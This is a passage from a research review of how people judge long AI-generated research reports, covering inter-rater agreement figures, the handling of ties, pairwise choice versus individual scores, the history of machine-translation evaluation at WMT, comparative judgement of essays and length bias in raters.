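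A third rater can settle this if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of two-way choices, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. If all three are better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit these figures. Researchers can then weight the votes by accuracy. If the 90% rater chooses A and the 70% rater chooses B, there is a 79% probability that A is the better report. *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort* (Rzhetsky, Shatkay and Wilbur, 2009) develops models of this kind, which give each annotation a probability of being correct. If raters differ in taste, the same calculation shows only how close each one is to the more common view.

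A third rater also makes agreed labels more trustworthy. If two raters agree 71.4% of the time and every pair has the same error rate, about 4% of the labels two raters agree on are wrong, compared with about 1% of the labels three raters agree on. If the pairs are instead a mix of easy pairs and pairs on which raters choose at random, 40% of the agreements between two raters are due to chance, compared with 25% of the unanimous votes of three.

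Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that more raters can matter more than a high kappa. In one example, two raters label 1,000 items with a kappa of 0.8, and about 11% of their matching labels match by chance. In another, five raters have a kappa of only 0.64, but chance explains 3.5% of the 660 items on which all five agree. They recommend testing algorithms only on agreed items and reporting the estimated noise. But a judge tested only on easy pairs will look better than it will perform in use.

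Two labels from different people also don't show whether either person would give the same label again. To find out, researchers can show a rater some pairs again weeks later, with the reports in the opposite order. If the disagreements come from random errors, a rater will match their own earlier labels no more often than they match another rater's, which is about 71% of the time in this example. If they come from taste, the rater will nearly always repeat the label. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's work on metaphor, people withdrew some of their labels when asked to review them four to eight weeks later, so at least part of the disagreement there was noise. A consistent rater can still be wrong, for example by always rewarding length.

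An adjudicator is a third person who reviews a disputed pair, ideally with both raters' reasons, and decides the final label. This works well when the adjudicator can check the disputed point, such as whether Report B has a year wrong. If both raters saw the wrong year but disagreed about how much it mattered, the adjudicator's decision is one more opinion. That decision also isn't independent of the original labels, so researchers should calculate agreement before adjudication.

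## How often raters agree on long reports

When two people compare the same pair of long reports, they pick the same winner about 70% of the time. Published figures range from 55% to 84%, but much of that spread comes from how researchers count ties, choose pairs and define agreement.

### The published figures

The largest set of labels comes from Lv and colleagues. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.412 to 0.444, so the sampling error in raw agreement is less than one percentage point.

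The experts' first-pass agreement may have been lower, because Lv and colleagues reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4 and had some pairs relabelled. The overall kappa is only just above 0.4, so a fair number of batches probably fell below it.

Han and colleagues at Google had two raters judge about 200 pairs of reports, each with one report from Google's research system and one from OpenAI's. The raters' scores matched 69.0% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so this result doesn't differ reliably from the 71.4%.

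Han and colleagues don't say whether the 69.0% counts exact matches on their seven labels or only the winner. Their tests of automated judges suggest that it counts the winner. One judge's scores matched the human scores 51.1% of the time, despite a correlation of only 0.07. Guessing would match about that often with two labels, but with seven it would do so only if one label applied to most pairs.

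Hwang and colleagues report the lowest agreement, 55.0% over 600 pairs of reports. They hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 computer science questions from real users, two experts separately ranked the same three reports, which came from a pool of six systems.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text and images, gives an agreement figure of 69.8%, which is most likely agreement between individual experts. Twelve experts took part, and three judged each pair of reports. The benchmark lists the 69.8% next to the rates at which automated judges matched the experts' majority vote, but it is probably not the rate at which individual experts matched that vote. If each expert's own vote had counted towards the majority, experts choosing at random would have matched it 75% of the time.

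Some other figures often appear next to these, although the tasks were different:

- In *DeepResearch Bench*, more than 70 people with master's degrees scored reports from four systems on 50 Chinese tasks, with three people per task. The preferences implied by their scores matched 68.4% of the time.
- In *OpenScholar* (2024), a study of a system that answers questions about scientific literature, 16 experts compared answers from three AI models with answers written by people. They agreed 68% of the time.
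- In *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, 31 experts compared answers from two AI systems. The benchmark puts human agreement at 84%.
- Hwang and colleagues' survey of benchmarks also lists DeepResearchGym, which compared seven systems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87.

| Study | Raters | Systems | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 3 of 16 per pair | Several models in one workflow | Not allowed | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
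| Han and colleagues | 2 per pair | Google's against OpenAI's | Allowed | 69.0% |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench* | 3 of 12 per pair | All those in the benchmark | Unclear | 69.8% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 2 of 5 per pair | 6 | Allowed; a tie against a win is a disagreement | 55.0% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 3 of more than 70 per task | 4 | Raters gave scores | 68.4% |
| *OpenScholar* | 1 to 3 of 16 per pair | 3, each against a human answer | Allowed | 68%, or 70% with ties merged |
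| *ResearchQA* | 31 in total | 2 | Tie or "both bad" | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | Unclear | 7 | Unclear | Cohen's kappa 0.87 |

### Which figures can be compared

The first three rows are the most alike. In each study, people compared two full research reports, and the figure probably measures how often they chose the same winner. The three figures are within three points of each other.

Hwang and colleagues' raters also compared full reports, but their agreement figure needs an adjustment for ties before it is comparable with the others in this group. *DeepResearch Bench* is also nearly comparable, but its raters scored the reports rather than choosing between them directly.

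The answers in *OpenScholar* were much shorter. Those written by humans averaged roughly 330 words, and those from the two versions of the OpenScholar system were 2.0 and 2.4 times as long. The 68% agreement also covers three labels (win, loss and tie), so raters would agree by chance less often than with two. Based on the average share of each label that the study reports, chance agreement would be about 42% and kappa about 0.45. This kappa is close to Lv and colleagues' 0.428, but the tasks differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

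The 84% in *ResearchQA* may not be agreement between two people. The benchmark scores automated judges against the label that most experts chose, and presents 84% as the upper bound for those judges. If it scored the experts the same way, with three experts rating each pair and each expert's own vote included in the majority, 84% would correspond to only 68% agreement between any two experts, in line with the other studies.

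DeepResearchGym's kappa of 0.87 is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. With two equally common labels, it would mean that raters agreed on more than 93% of pairs. Agreement could be this high if the seven systems differed greatly in quality, but Hwang and colleagues' table doesn't show how the pairs were chosen or how ties were counted. The figure isn't good evidence of how reliably raters judge closely matched reports.

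### When only one rater declares a tie

Hwang and colleagues let experts give two reports the same medal. If one expert rated the reports equal and the other picked a winner, that counted as a disagreement, just as if they had picked opposite winners.

This strict rule lowers agreement between raters who have different thresholds for a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of aesthetic judgements, some raters never declared a tie and others declared one on up to 25.7% of pairs. Two raters at these extremes could agree on at most 74.3% of pairs under the strict rule, even if they never chose opposite winners. Raters in that study who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

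Giving half credit for one-sided ties could raise agreement from 55.0% to at most 77.5%, not the 82.9% that Hwang and colleagues report. The experts disagreed on 45.0% of the pairs, so even if every disagreement were a one-sided tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points.

They must have used a different rule. Two simple ones would fit:

| Rule behind the 82.9% | One-sided ties | Opposite winners | Agreement with true half credit |
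|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for one-sided ties | 27.9% | 17.1% | 69% |
| One-sided ties left out | 33.7% | 11.3% | 72% |

If either explanation is correct, the experts chose opposite winners on only 11–17% of pairs, far fewer than you might expect from 55% agreement.

True half credit is also the fairest way to compare these experts with raters who had to pick a winner, because a rater who sees no difference and picks at random will match another rater half the time. For the same reason, pairs that both experts called a tie should get half credit, which would probably lower the totals by a point or two. The result would still be close to Lv and colleagues' 71.4%, so the tie rule may explain nearly all of the 16-point gap between the two studies.

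*OpenScholar* also gives a relaxed figure, but merging ties raised agreement only from 68% to 70%. Its experts declared ties on 7% to 14% of pairs, depending on the model, so there were fewer to merge. "Merging" may also mean something other than giving credit, such as counting a tie as a loss for the AI answer. Relaxed figures from different papers are therefore no easier to compare than strict ones.

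### How different the two reports are

Raters should agree more often when one report is clearly better. Hwang and colleagues checked this by recalculating agreement for selected systems:

| Systems included | Two systems | Three systems |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| The most different in quality | 73.1% | 64.1% |

The two best systems were the Allen Institute's own and a version of it built on a smaller model. The experts ranked the institute's system first and Perplexity's last, and these two were the most different.

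The pattern is expected, but its size is uncertain. Six systems form 15 pairings, so the 600 pairs include about 40 for each pairing. The 18-point difference between the two-system figures therefore has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the seven-point difference between the three-system figures has a margin of about 12. Meta found that raters agreed more often on clearly different chatbot answers, which makes a real effect more likely.

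Part of this drop in agreement probably comes from the tie rule. Experts have more reason to declare a tie when two reports are of similar quality, and a tie declared by only one expert counts as a disagreement. Agreement might drop less for the same two reports in a forced-choice study.

How researchers choose the pairs affects agreement for the same reason. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept only the two best per query, and *MMDeepResearch-Bench* selected its pairs to avoid trivial comparisons. Both choices lower agreement because they remove the pairs on which almost everyone would give the same answer.

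Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the raters. If Lv and colleagues had added one pair in which one report was clearly better for every two pairs in their dataset, and the experts had always agreed on the added pairs, agreement would have risen from 71.4% to about 81%. The experts would have been no better at judging the original pairs. Two versions of the same system are likely to be close in quality, so a developer comparing them should expect lower agreement than on a benchmark that includes weak systems.

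Removing flawed reports may also change what the experts disagree about. Most raters can use a glaring error in one report to decide between the two, but without one they have to weigh subtler qualities, such as depth against clarity, which reasonable people weigh differently.

### The question and the subject

*ResearchQA* filtered its questions to make it more likely that different experts would give similar ratings. A language model rated how much good answers to each question could vary, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed any question rated above 4. One example they wanted to avoid is a broad question about how three related ideas in machine learning differ, because experts may find the answers hard to rank.

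Many deep research requests are this broad, like the one about Japan's elderly consumer market. Even if the 84% figure does measure agreement between two people, it is probably too high for such requests.

Agreement also varies by subject. Lv and colleagues report these values of kappa, which convert to raw agreement if the two reports in a pair win equally often:

| Subject | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
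|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues suggest that raters agree more on law and science because claims in those fields are easier to verify, while arts and daily life are more subjective. This is plausible, but the raters had little time to verify anything, and there are other possible explanations. Paired legal reports may have differed more in quality than paired arts reports. Legal questions may also state their sub-questions more explicitly, which would make it easier to notice when a report misses one.

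The subject of a report affects agreement less than the rule for ties does. Agreement differs by about eight points between law and arts, whereas treating ties differently could move Hwang and colleagues' result by 14 points or more. Their questions were all about computer science, where Lv and colleagues' results would suggest relatively high agreement, but Hwang and colleagues still got the lowest figure.

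### Experts who value different things

Hwang and colleagues believe that much of the disagreement comes from experts having different ideas of what makes a good report. They base this on the smaller part of their study, in which experts rated separate qualities before ranking the reports. These experts differed over relevance and citations, and they gave different weight to background, informativeness, organisation and flow.

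The evidence for this is limited, because each expert answered only five or ten questions in this part of the study, which gives 15 or 30 pairs per person. The experts also judged reports on different questions, which they had chosen or written themselves. An expert whose rankings followed citations may care unusually strongly about them, or may have received reports that differed most in their citations. Having all five experts judge the same reports would separate these explanations.

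*OpenScholar* reports similar evidence from 59 explanations that experts wrote for their choices. Coverage was a key factor in 29% of them, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%. No single quality decided most comparisons, so two experts could easily choose for different reasons. But these percentages pool all the experts, so they don't show whether each expert was consistent from one pair to the next.

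*DeepResearch Bench* gave its raters only basic scoring criteria and let each person judge at most three queries, to collect diverse views. It then measured how consistently the three raters on each task scored the four reports. The consistency was negative on 13 of the 50 tasks, meaning the raters showed no shared view of which reports were better. Random scores would produce a negative value on more than half of the tasks, so overall the raters agreed more than chance would predict. It excluded the 13 tasks from two of its correlation measures, so those results apply only to tasks on which raters broadly agreed.

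Lv and colleagues' raters agreed only three points more often than the raters in *DeepResearch Bench*, even though they had detailed guidelines and had to pass a test against the researchers' own labels. The trained raters' lead might have been larger on equally difficult pairs. Lv and colleagues deliberately chose close pairs, while *DeepResearch Bench* included every pairing of four systems, some of them far apart in quality.

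A ranking of systems can be stable even when raters disagree about individual pairs. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models. These ideas are much shorter than reports. At least two experts judged each of 3,888 pairs, and they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60. Nominal alpha, which counts all disagreements equally, can't be higher than raw agreement, so the alpha here must count it as only a partial disagreement when one expert picks a winner and another calls a tie.

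The researchers then recalculated the ranking 200 times, each time leaving out a random half of the experts. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the original. Leaving out one research field at a time changed the ranking even less, with an average correlation of 0.998. So the ranking didn't depend on a few experts or on one field.

This test can't rule out differences in taste. A random half of a large panel will usually contain the same mix of tastes as the whole panel, so the ranking will stay much the same even if the experts fall into opposing camps. A small panel's ranking depends more on who is on it, as Sadab and Sakhawat found with their three emoji raters. Hwang and colleagues' panel of five experts is closer in size to that one than to *Ideation Arena*'s.

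### How much time raters have to read

Hwang and colleagues measured how long their experts took, while Lv and colleagues advised raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. *OpenScholar*'s experts averaged five minutes per comparison. *DeepResearch Bench* estimates that a PhD-level reader needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a single report thoroughly.

A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, and probably fewer when the text is technical. At that speed, the times allow the following:

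| Study | Time | Words per report, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, reading each report once | 10–15 minutes for two | 1,200–1,800 |
| Lv and colleagues, reading each report twice | 10–15 minutes for two | 600–900 |
| Hwang and colleagues, reading each report once | 45–50 minutes for three | 3,600–4,000 |

Lv and colleagues' guidelines require raters to read both reports twice. This would take 25 to 67 minutes per pair for reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words, the length that the Allen Institute's Asta tool produces. Raters who kept to the suggested time with reports that long must have skimmed, and the three-minute check for haste wouldn't have detected this.

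Hwang and colleagues' experts had time to read reports of this length once. With the longest reports, they would have had almost no time left to think about the ranking and none to open the sources. In *OpenScholar*, a human answer and an answer from the OpenScholar system came to about 1,000 words together. Five minutes was just enough to read both, but the experts also had to score each answer on several qualities in that time.

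Slower reading may or may not increase agreement. Careful readers should notice more of the same errors, which would bring their verdicts closer together. But they would also find more strengths and weaknesses to weigh, and might weigh them differently. Two hurried readers can agree just because both prefer the report with clearer headings. Agreement doesn't visibly rise or fall with reading time across these studies, but they differ in so many other ways that a real link could easily be hidden.

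Time is the main obstacle to careful reading. Three labels on each of Lv and colleagues' 5,651 pairs come to about 17,000 judgements, which take 2,800 to 4,200 hours at 10 to 15 minutes each. If the raters had spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of the two reports in a pair, the same labels would have taken 17,000 to 34,000 hours, or roughly 8 to 17 years of full-time work for one person. At that pace, they could have labelled only about 940 pairs in the original number of hours. Thousands of quick labels may still be better for training a model, since random errors partly cancel out, but a few hundred careful labels would be more useful for testing whether an automated judge can recognise a well-supported report.

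## Experiments comparing pairwise choice with individual ratings

Raters who compare two long reports agree about 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they would agree less if they scored each report on its own. Testing this requires the same people to judge the same items, or at least very similar ones, both ways. Several teams have done this with videos, paintings, image captions and translated sentences. In all of these experiments, people agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them individually, but the gain was sometimes tiny and every item was far shorter than a research report.

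### The same raters, both formats

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) studied computer-generated gestures. The researchers recruited 130 people online, of whom 100 passed the attention checks. Each participant watched ten pairs of short videos of a talking avatar and chose the one with the more human-like movements, or "equal". Each also rated the videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers varied which task came first.

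The average judgement of 12 people had an intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. For single raters, weighted kappa was 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. Single judgements were therefore unreliable in both formats, and most of the reliability of the averages came from combining many judgements. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, ratings from about 25 people would be as reliable as comparisons from 12.

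This comparison may overstate the advantage of pairwise choice, because the intraclass correlation counts differences in how generously participants rate as disagreement. A participant who gives both videos an extra point still prefers the same one. A fairer test would convert each person's ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair before measuring agreement.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested both methods on aesthetic judgements with the same experts. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities. They scored every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of each kind. On the same pairs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 for winners worked out from the scores. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared and on 29% when they scored. The advantage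 of direct comparison was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour.

The experts always scored first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The rating scale also had only five levels, so an expert rating 50 paintings must give the same score to both paintings in at least 18% of all possible pairs, even if the expert prefers one. A finer scale might have closed part of the gap.

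Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people how well captions described images. Average kappa was 0.69 when winners were worked out from ratings, 0.85 when people compared two captioned images, and 0.78 when they compared two captions for the same image. The 0.85 is high because most of those pairs were far apart in quality, and seven of the eight raters gave identical answers to all ten questions.

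The 0.78 figure is better evidence. The captions in those pairs differed by an average of 1.2 points on the original dataset's scores, compared with 1.4 points for all possible pairs of the rated captions. Pairwise comparison therefore did better than individual rating on pairs that were probably no easier. But each task had only ten questions and used different captions, so the result could be due to the particular captions used.

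The translation experiment gives the least support to simple comparison. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked and graded the errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, and just chose the better of two. The same three translators judged each item in every format.

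When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. It was 0.238 and 0.240 when they chose the better of two translations, and 0.251 and 0.359 when they marked errors in both side by side. Marking errors with both translations in view therefore improved agreement more than replacing the marking with a choice. Small differences are uncertain because the translators had marked the single translations a year before the other two tasks, and the researchers excluded one unusual rater from the Chinese-to-English results.

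| Items | Measure of agreement | Judged separately | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture videos | Intraclass correlation, average of 12 raters | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gesture videos | Weighted kappa | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Chinese paintings | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Captions for the same image | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Chinese–English translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
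| English–German translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |

The evidence on speed is mixed. Participants in the gesture study took about 25 seconds per page to compare and 31 seconds to rate, but they could play both videos at once only when comparing. Minni and colleagues found almost no difference (about 9.5 seconds per comparison and 10.2 per rating), because a comparison involves reading twice as much. They cite an earlier experiment on art in which comparing took 10 seconds and rating took 27.

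For a whole study, the number of judgements matters more than the speed of each one. The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, and took about a fifth as long as the one expert's comparisons. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because three of the five experts resemble the full panel more than one does, but they show that agreement per judgement is the wrong measure for someone with a fixed budget.

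### How machine translation moved from ranking to scores

Machine-translation researchers have switched between pairwise choice and individual ratings for two decades. Their main annual competition, WMT, began in 2006 with separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives). The levels were vaguely defined. According to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), a 3 for adequacy meant "much meaning" and a 3 for fluency meant "non-native English".

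WMT made ranking its official method in 2008. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), it did so because ranking took less effort and raters agreed with each other more. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that raters also agreed more with their own earlier judgements.

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an evaluation in which researchers from 33 groups ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time, with ties allowed. The ranking took 39 days of continuous annotation time in total. Agreement between raters was modest, with an average kappa of 0.357. Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers was higher, at 0.529. Unless they remembered those answers, at least some of the disagreement between raters probably came from stable differences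 in what they valued.

That year the organisers also tried direct assessment. Each rater saw one translation next to a human reference translation and used a 0–100 slider to rate how well the first expressed the meaning of the second. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) reported that system scores from this method correlated with the official rankings at 0.92 to 0.997 across seven translation directions. WMT adopted direct assessment as its official method in 2017.

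Cost was a major reason for choosing direct assessment over ranking. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the 20 systems in the English-to-Czech contest made 190 pairs. Graham estimated that ranking required about 8 hours of work per system and direct assessment about 2.5. Direct assessment also required raters to know only the language of the translation, so the organisers could hire inexpensive crowd workers for translations into English. However, the organisers discarded about half of the adequacy scores because the workers who gave them couldn't reliably tell normal translations from deliberately damaged ones.

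Direct assessment also avoided a bias in ranking, where a system could gain an advantage if its translations happened to appear next to weak ones more often. Because raters judged only one translation at a time, the organisers could also drop the 30-word sentence limit they had used for ranking.

WMT switched from comparing translations to scoring them individually because scores were cheaper to collect, and because averages over thousands of judgements put the systems in nearly the same order either way. None of its reasons was that people judge a translation more reliably on its own.

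The new method worked less well as translations improved. Song and colleagues report that it sometimes ranked high-quality human translations below machine ones. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined three WMT results in which machines had apparently matched or beaten people, and its evaluators returned to comparing translations directly. WMT has since added fuller descriptions to its scoring scale, which raised agreement between raters. In a related contest for automated scoring methods, WMT has had experts mark errors since 2021, a method that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) examined on a large scale.

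Developers of research systems can't simply copy direct assessment, because a reference translation shows every rater what a score near 100 should look like and a research report has no such reference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that giving raters the same scale isn't enough to justify averaging their scores. They cite a 2003 proof by Boutilier that averaging is sound, given a technical assumption, if raters also agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same values. They argue that open-ended writing can't meet this condition. According to Song and colleagues, direct assessment also needs 15 or more judgements per item to be reliable. Studies of research reports usually collect two or three.

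### Comparative judgement of school essays

Marking school essays is the closest human parallel to grading research reports, because neither has a single correct answer and the marker has to read the whole text and weigh qualities such as argument, evidence and style. In comparative judgement, teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns many of these choices into a score for each essay. Song and colleagues cite three studies to support the claim that comparative judgement makes teachers' assessments of writing more consistent and accurate.

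High reliability in essay marking describes the final scores, after several teachers have compared each essay with many others. Individual choices can be much less reliable. In the gesture study, weighted kappa was 0.23 for single raters, while the average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.77. A research report is usually compared with one or two others and gets two or three labels, so its result is based on far fewer judgments.

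Some essay-marking systems use adaptive pairing, in which software chooses each new pair from essays that have done about equally well so far. Close pairs are more informative than pairs with an obvious winner, but adaptive pairing can also make the judges look more reliable than they are.

Suppose four essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. If the software then pairs the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, the results will always fit a ranking, because one essay will have won twice and another lost twice. If it instead pairs A with D and B with C, there is a one in four chance that the results will go in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Adaptive pairing removes the contradictions that would have revealed the guessing, so a reliability figure based on how well the choices fit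 a ranking will be too high.

Researchers can avoid the problem with adaptive pairing by fixing the pairs in advance, splitting the judges into two random groups and checking whether the groups produce similar rankings. The painting study did this, and the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.84 for comparisons and 0.76 for ratings. Adaptive pairing therefore doesn't explain why comparisons produced more consistent rankings in that study.

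### How far the results carry over to long reports

The benefit of a common standard should carry over to long reports, at least in part, because some raters are more generous than others whatever the length of the item. The painting experts gained most on overall quality, which is also what raters of research reports usually judge. But if each rater scores both reports, the rater's generosity affects both scores and mostly cancels out, even without a direct comparison.

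The published figures for research reports are consistent with pairwise choice modestly improving agreement. Lv and colleagues' raters, who chose between reports directly, agreed three percentage points more often than the raters in *DeepResearch Bench*, who scored reports individually. But the two studies also differed in training, guidelines and choice of pairs, so the format may not explain the gap.

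Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested a different kind of comparison on short stories written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. They listed five results that earlier research led them to expect, such as a preference for each model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale showed only two of them. The researchers then asked people to read some of each system's output and estimate how likely they were to prefer one system to the other, and these estimates showed all five. This finding supports relative judgement for open-ended writing, but the raters were comparing systems after seeing several examples, not choosing between two stories.

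The advantage of side-by-side comparison may shrink as the texts get longer. A person can quickly look back and forth between two paintings or sentences. A rater who reads two 15-minute reports has to compare the second with a memory of the first, and may remember its structure better than its evidence. When Song and colleagues divided their translations into three groups by length, agreement in the side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest group. They suspect that longer texts put more strain on the rater, but short texts may also be easier to judge in any format. Even their longer set averaged only 72 words per item, far shorter than a report.

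With long reports, any time saved by comparing them side by side will almost certainly be negligible. Saving six seconds of deliberation matters when the whole task takes half a minute, but not when reading takes half an hour. A developer should therefore choose side-by-side comparison for its effect on the judgements, not to save money.

### Objections to comparison

A comparison can't show whether the winner is any good, and Wolfert and Kucherenko warn that a poor system may beat a very poor one by a wide margin. The simplest remedy is to collect some ratings as well. A rater who has just spent half an hour reading two long reports needs only a few more seconds to score each one.

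The painting study shows how to combine pairwise choices with individual ratings. The researchers chose a few paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely, at levels 2, 3 and 4 of the five-point scale, and used them as anchors. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and the anchors tied that order to the scale. With anchors, the scores from two statistical methods differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. For research reports, the anchors could be a few reports that experts had discussed and scored in advance. They would have to answer the same query as the reports under test.

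Pairwise comparison can take much longer than individual rating when there are many systems, and Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings for more than three. With nine systems and 15 minutes per report, one rater needs two and a quarter hours to score all nine answers to a query. Comparing all 36 pairs takes 72 readings, or 18 hours, if the rater reads both reports afresh for each pair. With only two systems, the rater reads two reports in either format.

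Having raters rank several outputs at once reduces the reading needed for each comparison. At WMT, ranking five translations gave ten comparisons for five readings, or about one comparison every ten seconds. Hwang and colleagues' experts got three comparisons from reading three reports. These comparisons aren't independent, because misreading one report affects every pair that includes it. Five long reports would also be hard to keep in mind at once.

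Another way is to leave out many of the pairs. The painting researchers used only half of the possible pairs in each category. To check whether this was enough, they had an AI model judge all the pairs and found that the ranking from half of its judgements correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. A model may be more consistent than people, so this doesn't prove that half would be enough for human raters. Wu and colleagues' test with two opponents per query suggests that a subset of pairs can also work for research reports, though it too relied on a model's judgements and was less reliable at separating two nearly tied systems.

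Comparison may also magnify superficial differences, because a rater who has to look for a difference between two nearly identical outputs may settle on one that doesn't matter. Song and colleagues' results for two pairs of Chinese-to-English systems with very similar output could be examples. Neither pair differed significantly when translators marked errors in one translation at a time (*p* = 0.28 and 0.21), but both did when translators chose the better translation (*p* below 0.001). Either the choices reflected real differences that the error counts missed, or they exaggerated trivial ones. For two similar pairs of English-to-German systems, however, direct choice found less difference than error marking did.

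Judging items separately can create false differences too. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw one at a time marked it consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. One system could lose points for an error that wasn't penalized in the other's translation. With the translations side by side, consistency rose to 68% and 79%. Ties also rose, from about 7% with separate marking to 16–19% when translators chose directly between the two. So comparison doesn't always exaggerate differences, and can also show that there are none.

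The painting experts who declared the most ties tended to agree least with the consensus, and the researchers suspect that these experts were overlooking real differences in quality. Frequent ties therefore aren't always a sign of care. A tie is more convincing if the rater has written down what each output got right and wrong.

For research reports, which rarely share whole sentences, the greater risk is that raters compare what they can see at a glance. They can tell immediately which report is longer or has more tables, but have to open the sources to check which is more accurate. Asking raters to list the main faults of both reports before choosing would direct their attention to substance, much as side-by-side error marking did for the translators, but it would also take longer. Song and colleagues estimate that a simple choice costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations.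 The saving would probably be smaller for long reports, because raters would still have to read them.

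## What sways raters besides quality

Raters' votes tend to correlate with easily seen features, such as a report's length, headings and number of citations. Different kinds of reasoning can produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the raters are biased.

In the bus example, Report B is three times as long as Report A and answers two more of the office's questions. One rater might pick B because a thick report looks thorough. That is a bias even if B is the better report, because an irrelevant feature has changed the label. Another rater might pick B because it covers battery life, a real merit that comes with the extra length. A third might pick A because they would rather read 1,200 words than 3,600, which is a legitimate preference.

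Researchers can separate bias from merit by changing one feature and keeping the content the same. If raters prefer a report more after someone pads it with repetition, length is swaying them. Taste is harder to separate from bias. One rough test is whether raters would stand by their choice if they knew what caused it. Someone who wants a short report will say so, but few people would defend choosing a report for citations that don't support its claims.

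### Length

The votes closest to deep research come from a public website where visitors compared answers from two anonymous AI systems that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,650 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. They added a term for the difference in length to a Bradley-Terry model and got a coefficient of 0.334, so a lead in length of one standard deviation raises a system's chance of winning against an otherwise equal system from 50% to about 58%. For simple factual questions, the chance rises to only 54%.

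These answers were far shorter than research reports, averaging 393 words even for requests that called for analysis. Extra length may matter less when both texts are already long. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. The same kind of lead in length raised the chance of winning to 59% among answers of below-average length, but to just under 52% among longer ones. The effect also varies between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length alone couldn't predict which answer people would choose.

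None of these studies changed the length of an answer, so they can't separate bias towards length from merit. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks, with prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, and practising lawyers compared the results. The document from the better prompt was longer in 99.3% of pairs. For 300 comparisons, the researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one. Lawyers who had judged the original pair then judged the new one. They chose the better document in 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the new ones.

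If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original lead. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range is from under half to nearly all of the lead. Part of the change may also reflect quality, because the new documents may have contained more useful analysis.

The lawyers' speed makes a real length bias more likely. The median comparison in the main study took 1.9 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three pairings, so they typically spent about six minutes on all three, enough to read roughly 1,400 words. Half of the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, so most lawyers must have skimmed. A rater who skims can still see which document is longer.

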